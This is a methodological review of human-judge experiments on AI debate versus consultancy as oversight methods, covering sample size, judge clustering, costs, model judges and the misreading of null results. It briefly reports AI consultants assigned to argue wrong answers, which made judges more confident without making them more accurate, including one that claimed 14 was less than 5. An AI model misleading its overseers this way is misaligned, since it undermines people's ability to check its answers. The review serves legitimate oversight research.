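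These percentages use the session as the unit of analysis, but only 68 people judged the 448 consultancies (about 6.6 each), and 51 of them also judged the 448 debates (about 8.8 each). If the sessions were independent, the standard error of the overall difference would be 3.2 points. An intraclass correlation of 0.10 between sessions by the same judge would raise it to about 4.1 points if the two conditions had separate judges. The 95% interval would then run from about 2 to 18 points, still excluding zero. This correction is probably too large, because most of the judges took part in both conditions, so differences in their skill partly cancel out.

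Claims also recur across sessions. If the sessions were spread evenly over all 121 claims, each claim would appear in three or four sessions per condition. Adding a correlation of 0.10 between sessions on the same claim would still leave the difference about 2.3 standard errors from zero. The researchers compared the two belief groups using mixed models with a term for the judge but none for the claim. One of these models tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between mainstream and sceptical judges, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13), so the gap between 15.2 and 4.7 points may be partly or wholly due to chance.

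The choice of judges might explain the overall result, although clustering does not. The debates took place after the consultancies, and the researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the original 68 for "thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning". The debate judges were therefore more engaged and had already practised the task. Initial accuracy was similar in both conditions, so the selected judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but engagement would matter mainly once the arguments began. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would have removed the effect of selection, but not that of practice.

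### Law students reviewing court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted judging. An American court can issue a *default judgment* for a creditor when someone sued over a debt does not respond, but court staff must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. The researchers recruited 66 law students to do these checks on real cases from Los Angeles. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case, and decided whether each case met seven requirements. Students were randomly assigned either to work alone or to see a language model's recommendations, with quotations from the case files so that they could verify them.

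With AI assistance, average accuracy per case rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94% (p = 0.0001), and reviewers spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Accuracy rose most where the reviewer had to search many pages for a fact. For example, it rose from 78% to 88% for the date of the last payment.

The analysis compares 204 evaluations from each condition, matched by case. Matching controls for case difficulty but not for differences between reviewers, and the reported tests contain no term for those differences. At 12 cases per reviewer, 204 evaluations come from only 17 people, although an even split of 66 students would put 33 in each condition.

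A p-value of 0.0001 puts the accuracy gain about 3.9 standard errors from zero. With 12 cases per reviewer, an intraclass correlation of 0.10 would give a design effect of 2.1 and reduce this to 2.7 standard errors, which is still significant. The gain would stop being significant at a correlation of about 0.25. That would be very high for single right-or-wrong answers, but these scores average seven decisions per case. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so stable differences between reviewers make up a larger share of the variation that remains. If single decisions had a correlation of 0.05 and were otherwise independent, the correlation for the averages would be about 0.27. The accuracy result is therefore weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.0001 would normally be. The time saving would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.8.

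The accuracy scores are also weak evidence because only 89 of the 1,428 requirement checks in each condition involved a real defect. A reviewer who marked everything as satisfied would have been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as the assisted students. The website also marked a requirement as satisfied if time ran out before the student decided, which may have raised the scores of the unassisted students, who were slower, and hidden part of the AI's benefit. Catching defective cases matters more to a court than average accuracy, but only 11 evaluations per condition involved defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. Unassisted students rejected 8 of them and assisted students 9.

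### Judges who guess

Some judges answer without reading the arguments. If a share $g$ of all judgments are guesses of this kind, a true accuracy of $p$ becomes

$$p' = (1-g)\,p + 0.5\,g.$$

The guesses pull both conditions towards 50% and shrink the difference between them by the factor $1-g$. With 20% guesses, accuracies of 74% and 84% become 69.2% and 77.2%, so a 10-point benefit turns into an 8-point one. Accuracies closer to 50% also vary more from one judgment to the next. The sample size calculation becomes

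$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.692\times0.308 + 0.772\times0.228)}{0.08^2} \approx 477$$

judgments per condition, up from 257. Even 10% guesses would raise the requirement to 349.

The figure of 477 assumes that guesses occur at random among all judges. If one judge in five guesses on every question while the others never do, the guessers' accuracy will be consistently low. That alone would create an intraclass correlation of about 0.04 in the condition with 74% accuracy and about 0.11 in the one with 84%. With 8 judgments per judge, the requirement would rise to about 715 judgments per condition, nearly three times the original figure.

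Motivated judges have lapses too. Participants in the study by Michael and colleagues competed on a leaderboard, but judges still overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they judged wrongly. The corresponding share for consultancies was 20%. Like guessing, overlooking an argument can reduce a method's measured benefit.

If researchers could identify and discard every guess, they would need only about 322 judgments per condition to keep 257 real ones. Using enough attention checks comes close to this. A guesser passes a two-option check half the time. If 20% of recruits always guess and everyone else always passes, guessers make up 11% of those who pass one check and 3% of those who pass three.

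Screening people before they enter a condition keeps the conditions comparable, but discarding sessions afterwards can create a difference where none exists. If debates are tiring to read and careless judges rush through them, a rule against very short sessions will remove more careless judges from the debate condition than from the other, which will raise the debate condition's accuracy. The COVID-19 study screened 650 people to find its 68 judges and later removed incomplete and unusually short sessions.

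Judd and colleagues warn that making a sample more uniform, as screening does, increases power but restricts the conclusions to people like those who remain. This may be acceptable for oversight, since a developer could choose its judges just as strictly. But screening would be misleading in a study of how well ordinary users can supervise a chatbot.

### Using stated probabilities

A judge who is 51% sure of the correct answer and one who is 99% sure both count as right, although the second has learned far more from the debate. The *Brier score* reflects this difference by averaging the squared gap between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

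In the COVID-19 study, judges' accuracy barely changed during consultancy, but their Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. The consultants had made judges more confident without making them more accurate, a harm barely visible in the accuracy figures. With debate, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

The power gained from stated probabilities depends on how well judges use them. If the underlying scores followed a normal curve, splitting them into two categories at the middle would discard about a third of the information, and a study would need over 50% more judgments to make up for it. Real judges are less consistent than this assumes. Michael and colleagues found that judges who stated probabilities above 90% were overconfident in all four conditions. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

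Overconfidence is a particular problem with the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, because a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 1% scores −6.6. A few confident mistakes can then dominate a condition's average and make it noisier than plain accuracy. The Brier score is safer for a small study because it caps the penalty for any single judgment at 1.

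## What judgments cost, and whether models can replace human judges

A human judgment can cost anywhere from a few dollars to more than thirty, depending mostly on how much training the judge receives. Nearly all of this money pays for people's time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a plan for experiments on group discussion, estimates that paying 750 people for an hour each would cost $9,000 to $11,250 in total, while the language model calls would cost $200 to $400. Many researchers therefore have language models do the judging as well. This provides thousands of judgments for very little money, but no direct evidence about people.

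### Where the money and time go

Recruitment platforms charge a fee on top of participants' pay. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that collect data from websites, reports paying 30 people a total of $270 for a human comparison and the platform Prolific another $90. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lists $1,480 in payments to participants and $493.33 in fees. In both studies, the fee was a third of participants' pay. The estimate for the group discussions leaves out this fee, which would add at least $3,000.

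Researchers also have to recruit more people than they can use. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants and kept 507. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across experiments, because the researchers adjusted it as they learned how long the tasks took and needed participants to arrive on time for sessions with several judges. Consultancy judges earned £11.48 an hour and debate judges £16.93 or more. These differences can affect the results as well as the budget, since better-paid judges may try harder.

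In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), crowdworkers judged a debate about which suspect was the culprit. They earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if they chose correctly. The researchers excluded 31 of 400 submissions. If the platform charged a fee of one third, each remaining judgment would have cost about $7. The 15 minutes also covered a questionnaire, instructions, a comprehension check, a practice round and questions afterwards. The interface enforced a minimum viewing time for each turn, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. At that speed, a 900-word transcript takes two and a quarter minutes to read, so preparation can easily take longer than the judgment.

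The time judges spend waiting also costs money. In the study by Khan and colleagues, when judges could question the AI debaters, each new round took 30 to 60 seconds to generate. Two such waits cost about $1 per session at $35 an hour. Human debaters are far more expensive because each debate then takes three people's time.

### The debate study by Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues ran one of the largest and most careful human studies of debate. They used the same science-fiction questions as Michael and colleagues, but the experts were GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. The study compared debate with consultancy, each in a static version, where the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, where the judge could ask questions.

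The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers through the platform Pareto and paid them $35 an hour, including during training. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 easy questions and saw the correct answers afterwards. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped nine recruits who often disagreed with the others or explained their choices poorly. They did not select on accuracy, because they wanted a method that works without an answer key. When they checked later, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave very similar results.

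The 21 remaining judges also spent one to two hours on a game that teaches people to state realistic probabilities. They needed this training because many had misunderstood the scoring rule and thought they should always give the highest possible confidence.

The researchers then spent five weeks on pilot experiments, collecting 2,362 judgments in seven batches as they varied the debaters' models, instructions and argument lengths. The final test took another four weeks and produced 953 judgments, with each judge receiving 47 questions. The whole project produced 6,476 judgments and took more than 1,000 hours of the judges' time.

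At $35 an hour, that is at least $35,000 in wages, or about $5.40 per judgment. But only 15% of the judgments were test judgments, and dividing all the wages among those gives about $37 each. That somewhat overstates their cost, because some of the other judgments produced separate results, including 519 that tested weaker debaters.

Judges were right in 88% of debates, 78% of consultancies, and 60% of cases where they saw only the question and the answers. They were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version, where judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, so asking questions did not help.

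Where Khan and colleagues report the p-values, they don't state which test they used or what they treated as the unit of analysis. The values are roughly what one would get by treating all 953 judgments as independent, but the judgments came from 21 judges and 47 questions, with four to eight judgments per question under each protocol. Every judge and every question appeared under all four protocols, so differences in judges' skill and question difficulty largely cancel out.

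Debate helps more on some questions than on others, and these differences do not cancel out. If the benefit had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error of each comparison would rise from about 3.4 to 4.4 points. The p-value would be about 0.01 for the static comparison and 0.13 for the interactive one. The static result would therefore probably hold under a stricter analysis, but the interactive result is fragile.

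The pilots make the overall finding more convincing than the interactive p-value alone would. They used different questions and several versions of the debaters, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers compared them. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the pilots and the final test. But the same people judged throughout, so the pilots do not show that debate would help other judges as much.

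Even with a larger budget, the researchers could not have added many more questions. People remember what they have read, so the researchers could use each story only once, which left 200 suitable questions for all the human experiments.

### How many judgments to buy from each judge

When each judge works under one condition only, researchers can spend a fixed budget on more judges or on more judgments from each. Let $C$ be the cost of recruiting and training a judge, $c$ the cost of each judgment, $m$ the number of judgments per judge and $J$ the number of judges in a condition. The budget for that condition is

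$$B = J(C + cm).$$

The variance of the condition's accuracy is the variance of one judge's average, $\frac{\sigma^2}{m}[1+(m-1)\rho]$, divided by $J$. Replacing $J$ with $B/(C+cm)$ and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\left[\,C\rho + c(1-\rho) + c\rho\,m + \frac{C(1-\rho)}{m}\right].$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. The first of them grows with $m$ because more judgments from the same person are partly redundant, and the second shrinks because the cost of training is spread over more judgments. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

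$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A’Hern, 2021) applies this approach to medical studies that take several measurements from each patient. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalent rule for trials that assign whole groups, such as schools or clinics, to a treatment.

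Suppose training a judge costs $100, each judgment costs $20 and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. The rule gives √(5 × 9) ≈ 6.7, or about 7 judgments per judge. The next table shows the cost of detecting a difference of 74% versus 84% with 80% power.

| Judgments per judge | Judges per condition | Cost per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | $30,840 |
| 4 | 84 | $15,120 |
| 7 | 59 | $14,160 |
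| 10 | 49 | $14,700 |
| 20 | 38 | $19,000 |
| 50 | 31 | $34,100 |

Collecting 4 to 10 judgments from each judge costs at most 7% more than collecting the optimal 7, so a rough guess at the intraclass correlation is good enough. Asking each judge only one question, or 50, would more than double the cost.

When training is expensive, each judge should make more judgments. At the prices Khan and colleagues paid, preparing one judge cost roughly $425, including the cost of recruits who were later dropped. With the same intraclass correlation and separate judges for each condition, each judge should then answer about 27 questions. If instructions and practice cost only as much as a single judgment, the best number is 3.

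The rule doesn't account for how many questions are available. It also assumes that judges don't tire and that what they learn from one question doesn't affect how they answer the next.

### A few trained judges or many crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are usually the cheaper way to gain statistical power. At $7 per judgment, the 514 independent judgments needed to detect a 10-point difference would cost about $3,600. If 20% were random guesses, the study would need 954 judgments, which would cost about $6,700. The cheapest design in the table costs $28,320 for both conditions. That would buy about 4,000 crowdworker judgments, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points if there were enough questions. Trained judges would therefore be better value only if debate helped them far more than it helped crowdworkers.

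A large group of crowdworkers also shows more clearly whether a result applies to people in general. With 21 judges, a few unusually good or bad ones can shift the average, and the judges may differ from most people because they were selected and had months of practice. By the final test, the judges hired by Khan and colleagues had each completed about 160 judgments.

However, practised judges may be the right people to study, since a developer that relied on debate could train its own. Crowdworkers who see a single debate in a 15-minute session have little chance to learn how to judge debates, and some topics take longer than that to understand. A null result with inexperienced judges might only mean that debate requires practice.

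Trained judges are still sometimes inattentive. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a judge chose the wrong answer, and found that inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. The most common problem in debates was different. In 67% of the mistakes, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, so better debaters would probably have raised accuracy more than better judges would have.

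### Language models as judges

Kenton and colleagues chose model judges to save money and test ideas faster. Their study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, including mathematics, computer code, logic and images, and took about 5 million model calls. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error across all 1,152 questions is about 1.3 percentage points.

A model can also answer the same question under every protocol, because it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. This let the researchers test many small changes, such as the number of rounds or the debaters' speaking order, and they found that most made little difference. Few teams could afford enough human judgments to test such details.

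Extra model calls cannot make up for a lack of questions, though. Kenton and colleagues often asked the same question twice with the answers in a different order, and rightly averaged the two results before calculating their error bars. On the image questions, of which there were only 128, they found no significant difference between debate and a judge model that answered alone (p = 0.11). If each condition had used its own 128 questions, the minimum detectable difference would have been about 15 points. Using the same questions for both conditions makes smaller differences detectable, but the study could still have missed a modest benefit from debate.

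More model judgments also do nothing about systematic differences between models and people. If a model judge's result differs from the human result by $b$ on average, the expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ independent model judgments is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single judgment's contribution. A larger sample shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The standard error reflects only the second, so a very precise estimate can still be wrong about people.

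Khan and colleagues tested both human and model judges, and debate helped both, but it helped the model more. GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, a 22-point advantage for debate, compared with 10 points for human judges. A human study planned around the 22-point advantage would collect about 70 judgments per condition. With the accuracies that people actually achieved, it would have only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

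Models and people also seem to find different arguments convincing. The team rated debaters with Elo scores, a chess system that estimates skill from wins and losses. With model judges, a debater based on Claude 2.1 scored 139 points higher than one based on GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. Carro and colleagues also found that human and model judges responded differently to debate.

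A model may judge more accurately than people without being a better substitute for them. *Judge AI* (2026) reports giving a language model cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had, and its decisions resembled those of students. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared models with human annotators on several datasets and found that newer and larger models generally matched the annotators more closely, but that the match varied greatly between datasets.

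Researchers sometimes want to study model judges themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker model give better training rewards to a stronger one. The judge in such a system would be a model anyway, so a model is the right judge to use in the experiment.

### When researchers swap the judge model

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured how many model verdicts it takes to reach the same conclusion as human votes. In their pre-registered study, five models from three companies judged the answers in 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The judging took some 60,000 model responses and cost about $157, or a quarter of a cent per response.

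For each pair of chatbots, Han and Kim drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 votes. They looked for the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of the samples favoured the same chatbot as the full set of human votes. They then did the same with each model's verdicts. The table covers the 23 pairs in which people preferred one chatbot by at least 60% to 40%.

| Judge | Pairs where 25 were enough | Pairs that took 50 or 100 | Pairs never reached |
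|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Two models needed fewer verdicts than people on many pairs of chatbots, because their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. The other three failed to reproduce the human preference on 26%, 35% and 70% of pairs, because the model either favoured the other chatbot or split its verdicts too evenly. Collecting more verdicts did not fix this within the sample sizes tested. Claude Opus and Sonnet agreed with people less than the smaller Claude model did.

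The comparison favours people somewhat because human votes also define the target, so human samples will always approach it as they grow, while a model's may not. The votes also record which answer people liked, which isn't always the correct one. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor result may not apply to the model in normal use. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

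Adding a second model is a weak safeguard. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority votes among models improve accuracy very little, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Pooling human judgments helped much more in the study by Khan and colleagues, where combining up to six answers per question raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Some of that gain may have come from the debaters, since each judge read a newly generated debate.

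Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human judgments to find out which model suits a task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of AI-written arguments, includes such a check. A model made 50,000 comparisons between arguments, and people then judged 50 of the pairs. Each participant received $4 for 12 judgments. If people and the model agreed on 80% of 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would extend about 11 percentage points in either direction.

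Close agreement on individual answers would not show that debate helps people as much as it helps the model. A model could match people in most debates and still be much easier to mislead in consultancy. Checking for this requires human judgments under both conditions, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about as many human judgments as a study without model judges.

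## How a real effect is reported as no effect

Human judgments are expensive, so oversight studies often end with an estimate too imprecise to separate a useful method from a useless one. Each restatement tends to make the result sound more certain. A wide interval gives a p-value above 0.05, the abstract reports "no difference", and later papers state that the method does not help. That claim may still be right, because a null result can also come from a task in which the method had little to contribute. Adding judges would make the estimate more precise but would not fix a poorly suited task.

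### From a p-value to "debate does not help"

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Judges could look at the story for up to five minutes per judgment, and they saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer. In one condition, they also read an argument for each answer, then counter-arguments. Before the counter-arguments, judges chose the correct answer 72.8% of the time with arguments and 74.8% of the time without, and reading the counter-arguments barely changed their accuracy.

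"Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions" found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy, and its results section gives no confidence interval for that effect. The abstract says that people "perform similarly" with or without arguments and that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format". The title is blunter than the abstract, while the closing paragraph is milder and allows that debate might help in other set-ups, such as highly technical tasks.

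Other researchers usually repeat only that debate did not improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites this team's work as showing that debate "did not improve the accuracy of judges in practice". Carro and colleagues write that short debates "fail to improve judge accuracy". Michael and colleagues write more exactly that debate did not *significantly* improve accuracy in these experiments, and they list reasons why.

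The team had already restated one of its own tentative results as a firm one. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which tested a single round of arguments, warned that its null result was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up". Six months later, the two-turn paper cited that experiment as having shown that a single turn of arguments "is not helpful to humans".

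Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, checked the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% discuss the possibility that a real effect went undetected. The first estimate may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted soft wording such as "the groups were similar" as a misinterpretation, and when an article contained both a correct and an incorrect statement, they usually picked the incorrect one. Still, none of the 599 articles stated what size of effect would be too small to matter, which makes a claim of no meaningful effect hard to defend.

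Researchers' expectations can also affect how they describe a null result. Carro and colleagues report two comparisons with a p-value of 1.0. In one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, and they conclude that consultancy does not improve accuracy. In the other, they asked judges about a topic related to the one debated. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they conclude that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics". A p-value of 1.0 supports neither conclusion.

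Low power can also become an excuse. Gelman and Carlin (2014) complain in *Beyond Power Calculations* that researchers often use power calculations made after a study to explain away results they did not want. Supporters of debate would have an obvious motive to dismiss every null result as underpowered. The three best-known null results from human judges have rather different causes.

### Two-turn debate with thirteen judges

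For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The analysis seems to include only 13 of them. Every judge worked both with and without arguments, so the test's error degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of judges, and the paper reports 12.

With 13 judges compared with themselves, a study has 80% power only if the average effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is that of the judges' individual differences, meaning each judge's accuracy with arguments minus their accuracy without. To convert this into percentage points, one has to know how many questions each judge answered, which the paper does not give. Suppose it was 50 in each condition, at an accuracy of about 80%. Chance alone would then make the individual differences vary with a standard deviation of

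$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{50}} = 0.08,$$

or 8 points, and the minimum detectable difference would be about 7 points. If arguments also helped some judges more than others, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable difference would rise to about 11 points.

The study therefore had little chance of detecting a benefit of 3 or 4 points, which could still be worth having. However, excluding abstentions, judges were right less often with arguments (about 78% of the time) than without (about 81%), and a confidence interval takes that into account. Under the two assumptions above, the 95% interval for the effect of arguments would run from about −8 to +1.5 points or −11 to +4.5 points. A benefit of 10 points would fit the data only if the individual differences had a standard deviation of about 22 points, as they might if each judge had answered only six or seven questions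 per condition. That seems unlikely, since the researchers assumed 200 responses in their worked example for the bonus payments.

The data are too weak to show that arguments make no difference, but they are evidence against a large benefit in this set-up. Low power explains why the result is imprecise, but the study probably didn't miss an effect as large as the 10 points that later studies found.

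There are good reasons to expect a small effect here. Judges who can read the story for five minutes do not depend on the debaters. They were already right 81% of the time, and if the ceiling is near the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated for similar questions, perfect arguments could have added only about 11 points. Parrish and colleagues also kept the judges who had been most accurate after seeing the story, who probably needed the arguments least.

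The paper also treats its non-significant results inconsistently, taking one difference as evidence of no effect and another as a pattern worth explaining. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges abstained unless they were at least 75% sure, accuracy without abstentions was 82% in both conditions. From this they suggest that arguments "may be more harmful in low-stakes settings". But their test found no significant interaction between arguments and payments, and with 13 judges, a drop of 3 points in one setting and none in the other could easily be chance.

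### Single-turn debate with thousands of judgments

The earlier single-turn experiment was much larger. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. They released arguments for 1,472 questions. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions: the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

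The appendix gives accuracies for three groups of questions, based on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. They wanted wrong answers that had fooled people reading under a time limit, or that people who had read the whole story considered the most tempting. About half of the wrong answers met both criteria.

| Wrong answer chosen because it tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
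|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reader | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

If the other half of the questions divides evenly between the last two rows, overall accuracy was roughly 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 71% with quotations and arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

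With 1,472 questions and three judgments each, every condition has 4,416 judgments. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about 2 points either way, and the minimum detectable difference would be under 3 points. They are not independent, because each judge answered many questions. But if the effect of arguments varied with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 10 points between judges, the interval would still extend only about 3 points either way and exclude a benefit of 1 point. An equivalence test could confirm this formally, but the interval already rules out low power as the explanation for this null result.

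Judges given both quotations and arguments were about 3.5 points more accurate than judges given the story alone, a difference larger than the margin of error. The paper attributes this gain to the quotations, which seems right. But in most debate experiments, the quotations are part of the debate. The single-turn experiment found no benefit from adding written arguments to quotations that debaters had already chosen, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

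It is less clear why the arguments failed to help. The 90-second limit probably wasn't the cause, because judges typically finished in under a minute, and in a pilot with other judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the payment gave judges no reason to spend longer, even under a longer limit. Judges earned $0.15 per question and $0.40 more for a correct answer, which the researchers expected to come to about $16 an hour. A judge who spent an extra 30 seconds per question on the arguments and became 10 points more accurate would have gained an average of 4 cents per question in bonuses and lost about 14 cents' worth of time.

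Parrish and colleagues instead suspected that the cause was how their writers worked and were paid. Writers worked independently, so nobody answered a misleading argument, and they earned five times as much for convincing a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one. The two-turn study added counter-arguments to test this idea. In a sample that the researchers read, 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the original argument, and the average quality was above 7 out of 10. Accuracy still did not improve. Missing rebuttals are therefore unlikely to be the main problem for judges who can consult the story, although the study was too small to exclude a modest benefit from rebuttals.

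In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 reported using the arguments and 21 reported that they had decided to ignore them, some after finding them misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. If the arguments had contained much useful information beyond the quotations, the judges who used them should have done better.

### Coding questions and unconvincing liars

The New York University coding pilots had both problems. Five people with no programming experience saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct output with help from one or two AI experts. They had earlier judged debates for Khan and colleagues, so they knew the format. In each of two pilots, everyone judged two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, for 10 judgments per protocol. In the first pilot, which used easy questions and GPT-4-Turbo as the expert,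 judges were right 8 times with debate and 10 times with consultancy. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that in the second, which used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, they were right 8 times with debate and 9 times with consultancy.

Pooling the two pilots gives 16 correct judgments out of 20 for debate and 19 out of 20 for consultancy. If all the judgments were independent, the p-value would be 0.34 and the 95% interval would run from debate being 37 percentage points worse to 7 points better. But there were only five judges and four questions per pilot, and both errors in the first pilot's debates came from the same question, so this interval is too narrow.

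But the upper limit of 7 points comes from an experiment that gave debate little chance to show an advantage. When judges are right in 95% of consultancies, no protocol can beat consultancy by more than 5 points. The experiment was meant to recreate a situation in which an expert can exploit a judge's ignorance, but the experts could not do so. Judges who knew nothing about programming could spot the consultants' failures. One question asked how many sentences in the text "Hello world" begin with the word "I". The AI consultant, assigned to defend the answer 1, claimed that the text met the condition in some abstract or metaphorical sense. In the second pilot, a consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5.

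In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it and about 66% when the consultant argued for it. These averages imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer, so the comparison is weak evidence, but Michael and colleagues had found the same reversal with GPT-4. These models were poor stand-ins for a deceptive system because developers had trained them to be honest and helpful. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the expert defending the correct answer then made more mistakes.

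The team stopped the project for these reasons. The postmortem says, "I don't see this as a negative result for debate", and argues that the high accuracy with consultancy shows the setting was not valid. The first pilot's accuracy figures and the transcripts both support this reading. Collecting a hundred times as many judgments would only have given a more precise estimate of how well non-programmers detect unconvincing lies. The pilots exposed the fault with only 40 judgments.

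Researchers can guard against this by checking how often dishonest consultants mislead judges before comparing protocols. If judges are rarely misled, the study needs more convincing dishonest consultants or harder questions before it recruits more judges.

### What changed before debate succeeded

Later studies that found a benefit from debate used far fewer judgments than the single-turn experiment. Each effect of arguments or debate below is relative to the alternative used in that study.

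| Study | Judge's access to the story | Length of debate | Alternative | Judgments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, 2022 | 90 seconds | One argument per side | Same quotations, no arguments | About 8,800 | About −2.5 points |
| Two-turn, 2022 | Five minutes | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Same quotations, no arguments | Not reported | About −3 points |
| Human debaters, 2023 | Quotations only | Until the judge stops | Consultancy | 250 | +10 points |
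| AI debaters, 2024 | Quotations only | Three rounds | Consultancy | 953 across all protocols | +10 points |

The most important change was probably that judges could no longer read the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in the earlier experiments may have learned more from skimming the text than from the debaters, and so paid them little attention. (They say both earlier studies allowed 90 seconds, but the two-turn study allowed five minutes, which strengthens their point.) Judges in those experiments also had a much higher baseline accuracy than judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, who were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time with debate.

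Researchers can make judges depend on the experts by hiding a text from the judges or by choosing unfamiliar topics, as Carro and colleagues did when they found a gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy only when the model criticising an answer was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairings of models met both conditions and showed significant gains, while the other two gave null results.

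Michael and colleagues also let judges ask questions and continue a debate for as long as they liked. A debater who may have to answer another challenge has more reason to avoid false claims. Asking questions probably mattered less, since Khan and colleagues later found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could take part.

There is more direct evidence that stronger debaters also helped. As Khan and colleagues made their AI experts more persuasive, model judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. The judges and the type of question stayed the same, so sample size cannot explain the pattern. The pattern also fits Michael and colleagues' explanation for their null result with GPT-4, which was that GPT-4 argued weakly on both sides.

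The comparison group also changed, so it is hard to say how much each difference mattered. The 2022 experiments gave that group the debaters' quotations without their arguments. The later studies compared debate with consultancy, a much weaker alternative. Debate could beat consultancy by 10 points even if the arguments added nothing to well-chosen quotations.

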